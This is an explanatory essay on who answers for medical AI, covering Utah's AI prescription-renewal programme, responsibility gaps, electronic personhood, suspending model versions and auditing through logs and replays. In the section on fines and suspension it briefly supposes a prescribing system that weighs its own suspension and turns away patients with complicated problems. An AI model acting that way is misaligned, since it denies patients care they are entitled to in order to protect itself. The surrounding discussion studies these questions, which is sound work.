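# Who answers for medical AI: accountability placed on the system, the hospital or the clinician

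## How medicine assigns accountability, and what AI changes

Hospitals and clinics use AI systems to read scans, suggest diagnoses and propose treatments, and in a few places these systems now renew prescriptions. When such a decision turns out wrong, someone has to explain it, and someone may have to compensate the patient. Medicine has long assigned both responsibilities to licensed professionals and the institutions that employ them. AI strains this arrangement because a system can now exercise the judgement that justified holding doctors accountable.

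In January 2026, a company called Doctronic began renewing prescriptions in Utah through an AI chatbot. State and federal laws limit prescribing to licensed professionals (ABC News, *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*, 2026), so Utah officials waived the state's requirements for the company. The federal Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical software, signalled that it did not plan to intervene (Associated Press, *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?*, 2026). Some doctors and legislators want to examine and license such systems much as states license practitioners. Others want hospitals and licensed professionals to answer for whatever AI they use and to keep the final decision.

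### Four meanings of "responsible"

The word "responsible" has several meanings, and arguments about medical AI often shift from one to another. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart distinguished responsibility that comes with a role, responsibility for causing something, legal liability, and the mental capacity that makes a person answerable at all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* applies his division to computers. Most questions about responsibility for medical AI involve a slightly different set of four meanings.

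In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, Bovens describes accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum that is entitled to question the actor and pass judgement. The actor must explain and justify its conduct and may face consequences. Moral responsibility means being an appropriate target for praise or blame, which on most accounts requires some control over the act and some awareness of its likely consequences. Causal responsibility means only having brought something about, so a storm can be causally responsible for damage. Liability is the legal duty to compensate a person who suffered harm.

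Suppose a factory prints the wrong strength on a batch of vials, and a supervisor notices but ships the batch anyway. A hospital nurse draws up the dose based on the label and injects it, and the patient dies. The nurse's injection caused the death, but the nurse did nothing blameworthy. The supervisor is to blame, having known about the error and been able to stop the shipment. The company owes the family compensation even if its directors knew nothing about the error. The hospital's head of pharmacy did nothing wrong and will pay nothing, but may still spend weeks explaining to inspectors how the vials reached the ward.

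### The existing channels

A licence to practise medicine is permission from the state, which a doctor earns through a degree, examinations and years of supervised training. Licensing authorities hear complaints and can reprimand a doctor, restrict the doctor's practice or end it. They do not compensate the patient, because their job is to protect future patients. In Utah, complaints about a practitioner's conduct go to the Division of Professional Licensing, according to *Frequently Asked Questions* from the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which is in charge of the state's AI programme. The Office's agreement with Doctronic, signed in October 2025, limits when the Division will act. Under the terms, available in the Office's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), the Division promises not to act against the company for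 unlicensed practice when the AI authorises a prescription renewal. It makes a similar promise to any professional whose only part in a renewal is to be the named prescriber and who has no direct contact with the patient. The Office nonetheless tells the public that there is "an accountable practitioner behind every order". By Bovens's definition this is only partly true, because the named physician may have to answer in court, but the licensing authority has agreed in advance to impose no consequence for that role.

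To win a malpractice claim, an injured patient must show that the doctor owed them a duty of care, which normally arises from a doctor–patient relationship. They must also show that the doctor did not meet the standard of care, meaning what a reasonably careful professional in the same field would have done, and that this failure caused the injury. A bad outcome is not enough, since careful doctors lose patients too. These tests require a professional whose conduct a court can compare with that of other professionals. Doctronic's terms of service denied that its service created a doctor–patient relationship. In the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), officials proposed deleting that denial for AI renewals, reasoning that the company was in practice exercising the clinical judgement that exposes doctors to malpractice claims.

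A hospital is liable for the negligence of employees acting within their jobs, even if its managers did nothing wrong. It also has direct duties to check the credentials of the people it lets treat patients, keep equipment safe, set sensible rules and see that staff follow them. American courts came to accept these duties after *Darling v. Charleston Community Memorial Hospital*, a 1965 Illinois case in which a young man lost a leg after poor care of a fracture. Many American doctors work in hospitals as independent contractors, which can limit the hospital's liability for their mistakes, though not for its own. Choosing an AI system and deciding which patients it may handle fit fairly naturally among the direct duties.

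Product liability law holds makers responsible for harm from products that are defective because of a manufacturing fault, an unsafe design or an inadequate warning, and in some of these cases the injured person need not prove carelessness. For prescription drugs and many devices, most American courts let the maker satisfy its duty to warn by warning the doctor, whom they call a "learned intermediary". When a system renews prescriptions by itself, there is no doctor to receive the warning. It is also unsettled whether such a system should be regulated as a practitioner or as a product. Doctronic's executives regard their AI as part of the practice of medicine, which states regulate, ABC News reported, while some experts think the FDA should oversee it. Treating the system as a kind of practitioner would point to licensing and malpractice law, while treating it as a product would point to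 federal review and product liability.

### From advice to action

How poorly these channels of accountability fit AI depends on how much the system does. Advisory AI makes suggestions, and a person decides and acts. Supervised autonomous AI acts while a licensed professional supervises and can intervene. Fully autonomous AI diagnoses, treats or prescribes without a person reviewing each case.

Accountability depends on which steps of a clinical action a system may complete by itself, and technical sophistication does not determine where the system falls on this scale. *A comprehensive survey of AI agents in healthcare* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) counted a system as an "agent" if it worked in repeated steps that built on one another, called on outside tools or databases, kept a memory of the task, or coordinated several modules. A system can do all of that and still only produce a draft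 for a doctor. In *Medical AI Agents for Clinical Decision Support*, Dinc and Ardic call the line between recommendation and execution critical. They would let agents search records and run calculations, but would require explicit human approval for high-impact actions.

Authorising is a separate step between recommending and executing. For a prescription renewal, recommending means concluding that another 90 days of the drug is appropriate. Authorising turns that conclusion into a valid order. Executing means sending the order to the pharmacy, where a pharmacist dispenses the tablets. Whoever authorises the order has final decision authority, which is the power and duty to accept, change or reject a proposed action before it takes effect. Someone who only sends an order already in force, or reads it the following week, does not have this authority.

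Utah's plan moves Doctronic along the scale in phases. For the first 250 patients, a physician was to review each renewal before it reached the pharmacy, so the AI was in effect advisory. For the next 1,000, the system would have supervised autonomy, sending orders directly while physicians reviewed every one afterwards. After that, physicians would review 5 to 10 percent of renewals each month, and the system would be fully autonomous for most patients. The state later tightened the first phase by requiring each group of medicines to reach 250 filled prescriptions of its own before advancing. In July 2026 physicians were still reviewing every renewal, and the company expected to move to full automation soon.

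### A renewal that should not have gone out

An invented case, built from real parts, shows how the channels and the scale bear on a single decision. A hospital offers its outpatients an AI system, made by an outside company, that renews routine prescriptions. A patient with high blood pressure asks it for another 90 days of lisinopril. The system checks the pharmacy record, questions the patient and finds nothing wrong. It authorises the renewal and sends it to the pharmacy under the name of a supervising physician who never sees the request. Six days earlier, a different clinic had tested the patient's blood and found a potassium level of 6.4 millimoles per litre (about 3.5 to 5 is normal), but nobody has told the patient. The old tablets would have run out that week. The patient takes the new ones and some days later collapses with a dangerous heart rhythm.

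Lisinopril lowers blood pressure by blocking the formation of the hormone angiotensin II. This also reduces aldosterone, the hormone that makes the kidneys excrete potassium, so the drug can make high potassium worse. High potassium often causes no symptoms until it affects the heart, so even a thorough and honest interview may not reveal it.

Doctronic's system may also lack relevant laboratory results. It consults Surescripts, a national network of prescription records. Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy says that Surescripts provides a fill record, not the clinical narrative in a full health record, and that a fill record does not reliably include electrolytes such as potassium. The planned interview asks whether the patient has completed the appropriate laboratory tests, but a patient who had blood drawn last week can truthfully answer yes without knowing the results. Officials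 defended the list of approved drugs partly by saying that it excludes drugs requiring routine laboratory monitoring. Yet the list includes lisinopril, and doctors ordinarily check potassium and kidney function in patients who take it. The same officials proposed requiring a recent blood test that includes potassium before renewing chlorthalidone, another blood-pressure drug, but proposed no such condition for lisinopril.

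Several people and organisations could have prevented the harm:

| Who | Information at hand | What could have prevented the harm |
|---|---|---|
| The other clinic | The potassium result | A telephone call to the patient on the day of the result |
| The patient | That a clinic had drawn blood, but not the result | Mentioning the test, or agreeing to share records |
| The AI system | The pharmacy record and the patient's answers | A refusal, or a referral to a physician, for want of a recent result |
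| The developer | That the system cannot see outside laboratory results | A design that stops when a needed result is missing |
| The hospital, as deployer | The same limit, if it asked before buying | Connecting the records, or keeping lisinopril off the list |
| The supervising physician | The general rules of the service, nothing about this patient | Stricter rules for drugs that affect potassium |
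| The pharmacist | The dispensing history, and the fact that an AI issued the order | Questioning the order and referring it to a physician |
| The regulator | The drug list and the missing data | Requiring a recent blood test before renewal |

Nobody in the table had both the potassium result and the renewal request. The clinic knew about this patient's potassium but not about the renewal. The developer and the hospital could know that such a patient would turn up eventually, but not which one. Even the pharmacist, whom defenders of the programme count as a safeguard, would have had trouble spotting the problem. A pharmacist quoted by Drug Topics (2026) pointed out that pharmacists can measure the blood pressure of a patient renewing lisinopril and Doctronic's system cannot, but this patient's blood pressure might have been normal.

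A similar accident could happen without AI. Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy pointed out that covering clinicians often approve renewals from a queue with little review of recent tests, and a Utah pharmacist may dispense an emergency refill based on the pharmacy's own file. Officials also conceded that the comparison has limits, since recent test results matter most in long-term treatment and a text exchange with software lacks what a clinician learns by examining or simply looking at a patient. If a physician instead approved the renewal from a screen showing only what the system collected, that physician would have final decision authority but still no potassium result. Adding a person therefore does little unless that person can obtain more information than the system had. How courts would divide the cost among these parties is a separate question from who could have prevented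 the harm.

No such accident has come to light in Utah. About three months after the launch, officials reported in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* that neither the company nor the public had told them of a serious safety incident. But physicians were authorising every request at that stage, so the report provides little evidence of how the system would perform without them.

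### The two positions

Under algorithm-centred accountability, an authority examines, licenses and sanctions the AI system itself. Eric Bressman, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania, thinks Utah has in effect begun "giving something that is not human a medical license". ABC News reported that he does not oppose AI prescribing but thinks the systems should meet standards as rigorous as those for human doctors. Lawmakers in Iowa, Idaho and elsewhere have introduced bills to license AI medical services formally. The reasoning is that authorities should scrutinise whatever makes the judgement. In the lisinopril case, the physician whose name is on the order can explain almost nothing about it, but an examiner could have given the system a thousand test patients with missing blood results and counted how often it went ahead. Suspending the system would then protect all the patients it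 serves.

Access to care is another argument against requiring a doctor to approve every order, because a shortage of doctors would still limit renewals. In the proposal that the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy attached to its agreement, Doctronic noted that all but five of Utah's counties are short of primary care physicians in at least part of their territory. Patients who cannot get a renewal may stop taking a drug they need.

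Institutional oversight means that hospitals and licensed professionals answer for the AI they use. Most of its defenders add that a professional should make the final decision. In March 2026, 11 members of Utah's medical licensing board asked the state to halt the Doctronic programme. Utah Medical Board (2026) argues that a refill requires clinical judgement, because someone has to reconsider the dose, look for side effects and new interactions, and judge whether the drug still works. Otherwise, patients may stay on outdated treatment for months or years. The intuition behind this is older and appears in a 1979 IBM presentation, reproduced in Blog of the APA's *Responsibility and Automated Decision-Making* (2023), which argued that because "a computer can never be held accountable", it must never make a management decision. A doctor can lose a livelihood and a hospital can lose money and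 reputation, so both have reason to be careful beforehand. The hospital can also do things that sanctioning the software would not achieve, such as connecting the laboratory records.

The two positions overlap, since a state could examine and license the system and also make the hospital pay for the system's errors. In Utah's mixed arrangement, an AI authorises renewals, but each order carries a physician's name and officials insist that they do not license AI companies to practise. Michelle Mello of Stanford, whose commentary TechTarget summarised, found the contract unclear about Doctronic's accountability if prescribing errors injure patients. The main disagreement is over whom the forum summons and sanctions, and whether a person must make the final decision.

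"Algorithmic accountability" also has a narrower meaning, the auditing of algorithms for errors, bias and opacity. Martinho, Sobreiro and colleagues (2026), in *Ethical Responsibility in Medical AI*, reviewed 187 studies, found that accountability was fragmented, and urged policymakers to make algorithmic audits mandatory. Someone who wants hospitals to carry all the responsibility can fully support mandatory audits, because an audit produces information about a system but doesn't determine who answers for the problems it finds.

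### Licence, legal person, moral agent

People in this debate often make three further claims together, but each can be true without the others. The most modest is that an AI system should hold a licence. A licence is conditional permission, and authorities already grant such permission to things that bear no responsibility. An aircraft, for example, has a certificate of airworthiness, which inspectors can withdraw. Licensing an AI system in this sense requires only that someone can test it, restrict its use and switch it off, and that a company or hospital answers for it.

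Legal personhood goes further, because a legal person can own property, make contracts, sue, and pay damages out of its own funds. The law made companies legal persons for convenience, without finding that they have minds. Utah's arrangement does not give the AI this status. Doctronic told Fortune (2026) that it carries malpractice insurance covering the AI, which in its view holds the system to the same legal standards as a doctor. But the policy protects the company that bought it, and the system has no assets to lose.

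A legislature cannot make an AI system a moral agent by passing a statute, because moral agency depends on what the system is. If the system were a moral agent, it could itself deserve blame for the lisinopril renewal, as the factory supervisor does for the vials. If it could not deserve blame, and no person had enough control or knowledge to be fairly blamed either, the result would be what philosophers call a responsibility gap.

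## Can an AI system itself be held responsible?

If nobody can be blamed for some harms from medical AI, one remedy would be to treat the AI system itself as the responsible party. The case for this depends partly on whether such "responsibility gaps" exist, which philosophers have disputed for two decades. It also depends on whether an AI system could do what a responsible party must, such as compensate a patient or answer for a decision.

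### The argument for a gap

The standard form of the argument comes from Andreas Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004). It runs roughly as follows:

1. Blaming a person for a harm is fair only if that person had enough control over what happened and knew the relevant facts.
2. When a machine learns its own behaviour, neither its makers nor its operators have enough control over it or enough knowledge of what it will do.
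3. The machine is not a fit target for blame either.
4. Some of the harms that such machines cause therefore have nobody to blame.

Matthias says little about whether a machine could deserve blame, because he is concerned with the people around it. The requirement that responsible agents have control and knowledge fits ordinary judgements about people. *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions* gives the example of a driver whose wheel comes off. She is blameless if she drove responsibly, had the car checked regularly and could not have foreseen the fault.

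Matthias argues that we can use the same requirement to decide whom to blame when the machine is a conventional one. The operating manual describes what the machine will do, so an operator who follows it is in control and accepts responsibility for the result. Someone who burns down a house with a candle is to blame for the fire, but the manufacturer is to blame if the candle explodes. But no manual can describe what a machine will do after it has learned from its surroundings.

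Programmers have less control over a neural network than over conventional software, and less still over a system that uses reinforcement learning. In conventional software, they write every instruction and can find the faulty one. A neural network stores what it has learned as a large set of numerical weights that nobody can read directly, so its makers have to infer its behaviour from tests. In reinforcement learning, a system tries out actions and adjusts to the results, so some errors are a necessary part of learning.

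One of Matthias's examples is a system that researchers built to identify lung cancer cells in biopsy images, for use in places without an experienced pathologist. They designed it to rarely miss a cancer, which meant more false alarms. Matthias thinks that if it diagnoses cancer in a healthy patient, the programmer did the best anyone could and cannot justly be blamed. Having an expert confirm every result would defeat the purpose of a system meant for places without one.

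This example is weaker than it looks, because the designers knew about the false alarms and chose to accept them. They can defend that choice, and others can criticise it. Matthias answers, in a note about lifts, that a statistical fact is no guarantee against errors and so does not help to assign responsibility. But in medicine, a doctor who prescribes a drug that causes serious bleeding in 1 patient in 100 still has to justify prescribing it to patients of that kind, even though the doctor cannot know which patient will bleed.

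Matthias also wrote largely about machines that keep learning while in use. Developers of clinical AI usually freeze a model before release and change it through updates, so they can test the version that will be used on patients. These models can still behave unexpectedly, though less dramatically, because neural networks are opaque and patients vary. Matthias also mostly treats moral responsibility and legal liability together, which makes the gap look wider than it is, since a company can owe compensation even when nobody in it is to blame.

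### The gap at the bedside

Habli, Lawton and Porter (2020), in *Artificial intelligence in health care*, apply the argument to AI Clinician, a system that researchers at Imperial College London developed for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Sepsis can cause a dangerous fall in blood pressure. Doctors treat this with intravenous fluids and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, but disagree about the right balance. AI Clinician uses 48 features of a patient's record to recommend doses of both for each four-hour period. The researchers trained it on past patients' records with the goal of avoiding death. At the time, it was a proof of concept and nobody was using it to treat patients.

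Habli and colleagues set out the two conditions for moral responsibility more carefully than Matthias does. In their account, a loss of control that came from recklessness does not excuse people, and neither does ignorance that came from negligence.

AI Clinician weakens both conditions, even though a doctor makes the final decision. The doctor controls whether to follow a recommendation but not how the system arrives at it. The designers could not give the system everything a doctor notices. For example, electronic records do not capture the water a patient loses through the skin and breath, so the system might recommend more fluid for someone who is visibly waterlogged. It might also treat an extreme blood result as real when a doctor would dismiss it as a laboratory error. Its mathematical model does not account for the patient's earlier states, so it could recommend sudden changes in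 vasopressor dose that go against usual practice. Neither doctors nor the designers can fully see how the system weighs the data.

Habli and colleagues conclude that nobody involved "robustly" meets the traditional conditions for moral accountability for an AI system's decisions. They don't propose blaming the system. They want assessments of moral accountability to include developers and safety engineers as well as clinicians, and they think our conception of responsibility needs updating.

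Much depends on the word "robustly". The sepsis example shows that people have less control and understanding with the system than without it, but not that they have too little to be responsible. *Find the Gap* points out that people routinely have gaps in knowledge and control. If such gaps were enough to cancel responsibility, we could make no sense of responsibility in ordinary life. Doctors prescribed lithium for decades without knowing how it steadied a patient's mood, but they were still responsible for the dose and for checking the blood level. To establish a responsibility gap, someone would have to say how much control is enough and show that everyone involved had less. Neither Matthias nor Habli and colleagues supply such a threshold.

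### Denying the gap

The philosopher Daniel Tigard rejects the idea of a responsibility gap in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*. *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* summarises his argument as a dilemma. If we can trace responsibility for the harm to a human being, there is no gap. If we cannot, and machines are not fit targets for blame, then there is no responsible party left to find, and it was a mistake to demand someone to blame.

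The second half of this dilemma is weaker than it seems. Matthias also thinks that blaming anyone in these cases would be unjust, so he and Tigard could agree about every fact of a patient's death. They differ over whether it is troubling that nobody is to blame. The lack of anyone to blame isn't troubling when lightning kills someone, but a hospital chose to use the AI system and a company sold it, so a bereaved family can reasonably expect more from them.

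Another reply is that people accept responsibility for a system when they choose to deploy it. In a doctoral thesis, Porter, one of the three researchers who wrote about sepsis, treats the use of an autonomous system as delegation and traces responsibility, even for unforeseen harm, to the human principals behind it. According to an article on AIhub, blaming a failure on a system's "autonomous nature" draws scrutiny away from human decisions about training, permissions and deployment.

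The reply works well for the lisinopril renewal. The hospital could have found out that the system lacked outside laboratory results, yet it kept lisinopril on the list. The hospital's ignorance about this patient came from a decision it could have made differently. By the standards of Habli and colleagues, that looks like negligence, and there is no gap to explain.

Blame is harder to assign when the hospital has been more careful. Suppose it connects the laboratory records, removes the drugs it cannot monitor, and tests the system on past cases. It finds a serious error in 1 of every 10,000 renewals, compared with 2 in 10,000 for the physicians who did the work before. With 50,000 renewals a year, it can expect about 5 serious errors instead of 10. Then the system misreads an unusual record in a way that no test had revealed, and a patient dies. The hospital's managers were right to accept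 the known risk, and it is hard to see what they should feel guilty about. They are still the people to ask about the death because they chose to deploy the system, but that choice does not make them blameworthy.

In *AI and Responsibility*, Kiener describes a kind of responsibility without blame, which he calls strict moral answerability. A person is answerable for a harm if they caused it and had an obligation to guard against that type of harm, even if they did everything the obligation required. Kiener's main example is a lorry driver who, through bad luck, runs over a child. The driver did nothing wrong, but it would be callous to shrug and leave. The child's parents can demand that he acknowledge his part, explain what precautions he took and assure them that he takes such harm seriously. It may be enough for him to say that he did his best and that the failure was beyond his control.

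If an AI system drives the lorry, the engineers, testers, interface designers and users may all have contributed to an accident they had a duty to prevent. Kiener therefore thinks that AI makes many people responsible. Other philosophers tie answerability to a person's judgement and deny that the blameless driver is answerable, and Kiener admits that his argument is not conclusive. His view still fits the careful hospital better than blaming it or holding no one answerable. But if a dozen people all owe the family an answer, each can wait for someone else to give it.

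In *Beyond the algorithm*, Cano Abadía and Goisauf (2026) reviewed the literature on AI in radiology and cancer care and found strong agreement that responsibility belongs with people and institutions. They warn that calling an AI system an "assistant" or an "ally" can suggest a moral status that it lacks. In a survey they cite, men having prostate scans held hospitals responsible first, then radiologists, then developers.

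So the gap in blame is probably real but narrow. It covers harms that remain after competent people have tested a system and had good reason to use it, and medicine already has such harms without AI. The gap gives little reason to blame the AI system itself, although a system would not have to be blameworthy to be a legal person.

### Electronic persons

In February 2017 the European Parliament voted 451 to 138, with 20 abstentions, to ask the European Commission for legislation on robots (European Parliament, *Civil law rules on robotics*). The resolution asked the Commission to consider several ways of handling damage (European Parliament, 2017). The most famous was to eventually make the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons" responsible for making good any damage they cause.

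The idea was the last item on a list of options that included compulsory insurance, a compensation fund, and a public register linking each robot to its fund. Manufacturers and owners who paid into a fund might have their own liability limited. The same resolution stated that, at least for the present, responsibility must lie with a human, and that the final decision in robotic surgery must always remain with a human surgeon.

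Even so, electronic personhood provoked an open letter to the Commission from Nathalie Nevejans, a law lecturer at the University of Artois. Euronews (2018) reported that more than 150 experts had signed it by April 2018. *Legal Status of Robots* (2018), a RENFORCE Blog post by one of the signatories, put the total at 257 people by June. The signatories thought science fiction had led the Parliament to overestimate robots, and they rejected its premise that autonomous machines make it impossible to hold humans liable.

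They also argued that no existing kind of legal person would suit a robot. In a passage that Gizmodo quoted, they wrote that a robot modelled on a natural person would hold human rights, including rights to dignity and pay. A robot could not be modelled on a company either, because a company has natural persons behind it "to represent it and direct it", as UP' Magazine's report of the letter roughly puts it.

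The worry about human rights is the weaker of these two arguments, because legislatures can grant some rights and duties without the rest. *Legislating Nonpersonhood* (Liebman, 2026) describes two leading theories of legal personhood. Under the orthodox theory, a legal person is anything to which the law gives rights or duties, and ships and municipalities already qualify. Under the bundle theory, personhood is a cluster of separate legal capacities, such as holding fundamental rights or being open to liability claims. Under either theory, a state could make an AI system liable for damages without giving it a right to dignity. The stronger argument, about the people behind the company, bears on what an electronic person could actually do.

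The Commission did not take up the idea, and some American states have since ruled it out. Liebman recounts that Idaho in 2022 and Utah in 2024 passed laws denying legal personhood to AI, animals and the natural environment. The Utah sponsor said that his bill limited personhood to human beings, "and that's it", although companies remain legal persons in both states. Utah allows an AI system to renew prescriptions but forbids its courts and agencies to treat it as a person, so a state can consider licences for AI services without reopening the question of personhood.

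### The analogy with companies

The best case for electronic personhood sets aside whether machines have minds, as the law already does with companies. Someone injured by a company can sue a single defendant that has money, without working out which employee made the mistake. The philosopher Christian List, whose work *Tragic Choices* also discusses, has argued that some AI systems resemble group agents such as companies closely enough to bear a form of moral and legal responsibility. An electronic person with its own insured fund might spare the lisinopril patient from having to sue a developer, a hospital, a physician and a pharmacy who all blame one another.

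An AI system has no assets until someone provides them, and whoever does will want to provide little. If a developer set up its system as a legal person with $1 million and a court awarded a patient's family $4 million, the family would lose $3 million unless they could also sue the developer, even though making the system a legal person was supposed to help them. This risk is inherent in the company model, since people form companies partly to limit their own liability, as Local News Matters notes.

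In 2017, the computer scientist Joanna Bryson and the law professors Mihailis Diamantis and Tom Grant warned that new kinds of legal person have sometimes been accountable but had no funds, or been fully funded but could not be held accountable. Bryson (2018), in *How do we hold AI itself accountable*, gives the two lawyers most of the credit for their joint paper. A legislature could make sure patients get paid by requiring, say, $10 million of insurance for every AI system that is made a legal person. But it could place the same requirement on developers or hospitals, as most countries do on car owners. Patients would be paid either way, so making the system a legal person would only add a name to the court papers.

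A larger difference between companies and AI systems is how punishment affects them. A fine affects a company because shareholders lose money and directors may lose their jobs, which gives people with power over the company a reason to change what it does. In *Artificial Moral Responsibility*, Tigard (2021) cites company fines to support his view that people can also hold machines responsible in a limited sense. He grants that this is less than the full moral responsibility people bear, and that sanctions would probably work less well on a system more intelligent than humans.

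Fining today's prescribing system by taking money from its fund would not change its next decision. A developer could use the fine as a training signal, but the developer would then be doing the correcting and could have done it without a fine. Engineers might some day build a system that weighs the risk of its own suspension, but it would not necessarily treat patients better. It might turn away anyone with complicated problems, much as some doctors avoid risky patients for fear of lawsuits. If punishment is instead meant to give wrongdoers what they deserve, it assumes that the system is a moral agent.

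The remaining option is to demand an explanation, which some accounts discussed in *Technological Answerability and the Severance Problem* treat as one of the main ways people hold one another responsible. A language model can produce a fluent explanation of why it renewed a prescription, and even an apology, but whether the explanation matches the process that produced the decision is a technical question. For Kiener, an answer also includes assurance about how the speaker will act in future. The system cannot promise that its next version will behave differently, because the developer decides that. When a company has to explain itself, a court can summon an officer who swears an oath, risks prosecution for lying, and may have authority to change the company's procedures.

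People can answer for an AI system even when its workings are opaque. Mishra argues in *Black-box AI in Medicine* that medicine can use AI accountably without explanations of a model's inner reasoning. Hospital managers can tell a family why they trusted the system, how they tested it and what they did after the patient died, even if nobody can trace the computation. Making the system a legal "electronic person" would not remove the need for people to answer for it, just as officers answer for a company, and the family could have questioned those same people anyway.

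### Suspending a model and replacing it

Suspension seems more promising than a fine, because it needs no fund and no guilty mind. Suppose the lisinopril patient dies and the state suspends version 4.1 of the renewal system. Three weeks later the developer releases version 4.2, after some further training on unrelated tasks. Given 1,000 simulated patients without a recent potassium result, version 4.1 renews the drug for 930 and version 4.2 for 925.

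If the state's order names only version 4.1 of a model, it penalizes a set of weights that the developer no longer needs. Software has no natural boundary, so the developer can change a few weights and truthfully call the result a new model, or run the old one in another hospital under a different product name. Suspending a doctor is different because the doctor's habits and knowledge are in one person, and no near-duplicate can take over the clinic.

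Banning every version that closely resembles the old one would be a mistake, though. The developer could leave the weights of 4.1 unchanged, connect the model to laboratory records, and add a rule that blocks any lisinopril renewal without a recent potassium result. This would fix the fault without changing the model. A completely new model without those records could repeat the fatal renewal. The failure lay in the whole service, including the data it receives, the drugs on its list and the rules for referring a patient to a physician. An appropriate suspension would cover that service, under any name or version number, until the developer showed that it refuses renewals like the fatal one.

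The order against version 4.1 protected patients for three weeks, though it disadvantaged those who could not get a renewal elsewhere. Its deterrent effect depends on how much money the company lost. If the company lost $60,000 in fees, and connecting the laboratory records would have cost $500,000, eight such suspensions would still have cost it less than connecting the records. The order could not deter the model, which had nothing to lose, and version 4.2 contains no trace of the suspension unless the developer adds one.

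The suspension also corrected little, as the 925 renewals show. Even a good repair would be a limited response to the death. Tigard counts forward-looking work on the technology itself among the ways to restore accountability. *Mele's Digital Zygote* objects that debugging a network is appropriate but does not regulate developers who release unsafe products. A developer that expects to repair faults after they appear can leave patients to discover them.

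The family has received no money from the suspension, and nobody has had to explain the renewal to them. Making version 4.1 an electronic person could leave the family worse off. The developer might retire it with little money in its fund and move the business to version 4.2, a separate person with no debts. Companies have tried this, and courts sometimes make the successor pay what its predecessor owed. To do that here, a judge would have to look beyond the two versions to the people who replaced one with the other.

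## Auditing an AI system through records, benchmarks and explanations

Investigators need a record from the moment of the decision to find out why a system renewed lisinopril for a patient with dangerously high potassium. They also need to know whether such errors are rare or routine. Algorithmic accountability in its narrower sense, the auditing of algorithms, is meant to answer these questions.

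### What to record

Hospitals already log who opens a patient's electronic record, but those logs do not capture what a model received or what it produced. Noori, Boussina and colleagues (2025), in *A global log for medical AI*, found no widely adopted standard for recording each use of AI in care, so they proposed one, called MedLog. Each time a model runs, MedLog creates a record with nine fields:

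- a header with the time and an identifying number
- the version of the model
- the person or program that called it
- the patient
- the inputs
- intermediate material, such as documents the model retrieved
- the output
- what happened to the patient afterwards
- feedback from users

MedLog fills in the first five fields when the model starts, so a record exists even if the model then crashes. For the lisinopril renewal, the recorded inputs would be the pharmacy record and the patient's answers, with no potassium value. An investigator could learn most of what went wrong from that omission. The outcome field might well stay empty, because a patient who collapses may be taken to a hospital with no connection to the renewal service.

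Logs can also become very large. A model that predicts missed appointments in New York produced 2.9 million records in about eight months. Noori and colleagues therefore let hospitals keep detailed traces only for a sample of cases, for risky ones, or after a major update. A random sample is enough to estimate how often a system makes mistakes, but it will usually not include the specific case a family asks about.

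### Replaying a decision

An investigator can replay a decision by running the same inputs through the same version of the system, then change one input at a time to see which ones the decision depended on. *Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents Decision2Care, a system designed to allow this kind of review. It works up patients in emergency and intensive care and never writes out a decision as text.

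Decision2Care consists of a decision model and a separate program called the controller. The model takes the patient's record so far as input and gives a probability for every option on a fixed list. The controller then applies fixed rules to these probabilities. For the next action, such as an examination, a scan or the final diagnosis, the probabilities add up to 1 and the controller carries out the most probable option. For a particular blood test, the controller orders the test if its probability is at least 0.5. Each action uncovers the matching part of the patient's record, which is added to the evidence for the next question. The log keeps every question, the evidence available at that point, the probabilities and the rule.

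One patient had abdominal pain shortly after surgery to remove the gallbladder. From the history alone, the system gave a probability of 0.89 to cholecystitis (inflammation of the gallbladder), even though the gallbladder had been removed, and 0.05 to pulmonary embolism (a blood clot in the lungs), which was the correct diagnosis. The probability of pulmonary embolism rose to 0.45 after a CT scan of the abdomen and 0.96 after one of the chest. A reviewer can see from these probabilities both the early error and the scan that corrected it.

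A work-up takes about two seconds, so the researchers could repeat the diagnosis many times with evidence missing. Among 37 pancreatitis patients with results for lipase and amylase, the enzymes doctors measure to diagnose the disease, deleting those results lowered accuracy by 54 percentage points. Deleting any other source of evidence changed nothing, so the system was relying on the tests that guidelines recommend.

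The evaluation used past records of 546 emergency admissions to a Boston hospital, covering 12 diseases. Decision2Care diagnosed 86.5 percent correctly. A rival agent built on language models scored between 86.1 and 91.7 percent, depending on the model, but took more than 90 seconds per patient. Decision2Care's accuracy was 99.9 percent for appendicitis but 45.7 percent for pneumonia. The system also gave a confidence level for each diagnosis, and it was right in 265 of the 269 cases where that level was at least 0.70.

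Bao and colleagues traced each of the four confident errors to a single imaging report. In one case, the patient had pancreatitis, but an ultrasound report described the findings as "compatible with acute cholecystitis", and the system adopted that diagnosis without ever ordering pancreatic enzyme tests. When the researchers added the missing lipase result, the diagnosis stayed wrong, but the system's confidence fell to 0.62, low enough to send the case to a clinician. In the other three cases, deleting the imaging report produced the correct diagnosis.

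This audit is more informative than most AI systems allow, but it has limits. The log records that a chest scan raised a probability to 0.96, but not how the model arrived at that number. The main decision model does not always give the same answer when a request is repeated, so a replay may not reproduce a borderline decision. Overall accuracy, however, varied only from 85.9 to 87.0 percent across five runs. The fixed list stops the system from inventing a test, but it also rules out any action the designers forgot to include.

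The evaluation was also retrospective. The researchers knew which diagnoses were wrong before they audited them, which a hospital reviewing current patients would not know. They have not yet shown whether diagnoses made with a confidence of 0.9 would be correct nine times in ten at a new hospital, or whether clinicians who read the log would catch errors in time.

### Accuracy by patient group and over time

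A system can be accurate on average and still serve some patients badly, so auditors need a measure of accuracy that they can calculate for each group of patients. For models that produce risk scores, they often use the AUROC, the chance that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who deteriorates than to one who does not. An AUROC of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

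Noori and colleagues kept logs of a warning system in an intensive care unit in Bern, Switzerland. For circulatory failure, the system's AUROC was 0.87 for men and 0.81 for women. For respiratory failure, it was 0.97 for patients under 50 and 0.82 for those aged 65 or over. Only 64 of the unit's 212 patients were women, so the difference between the sexes is uncertain.

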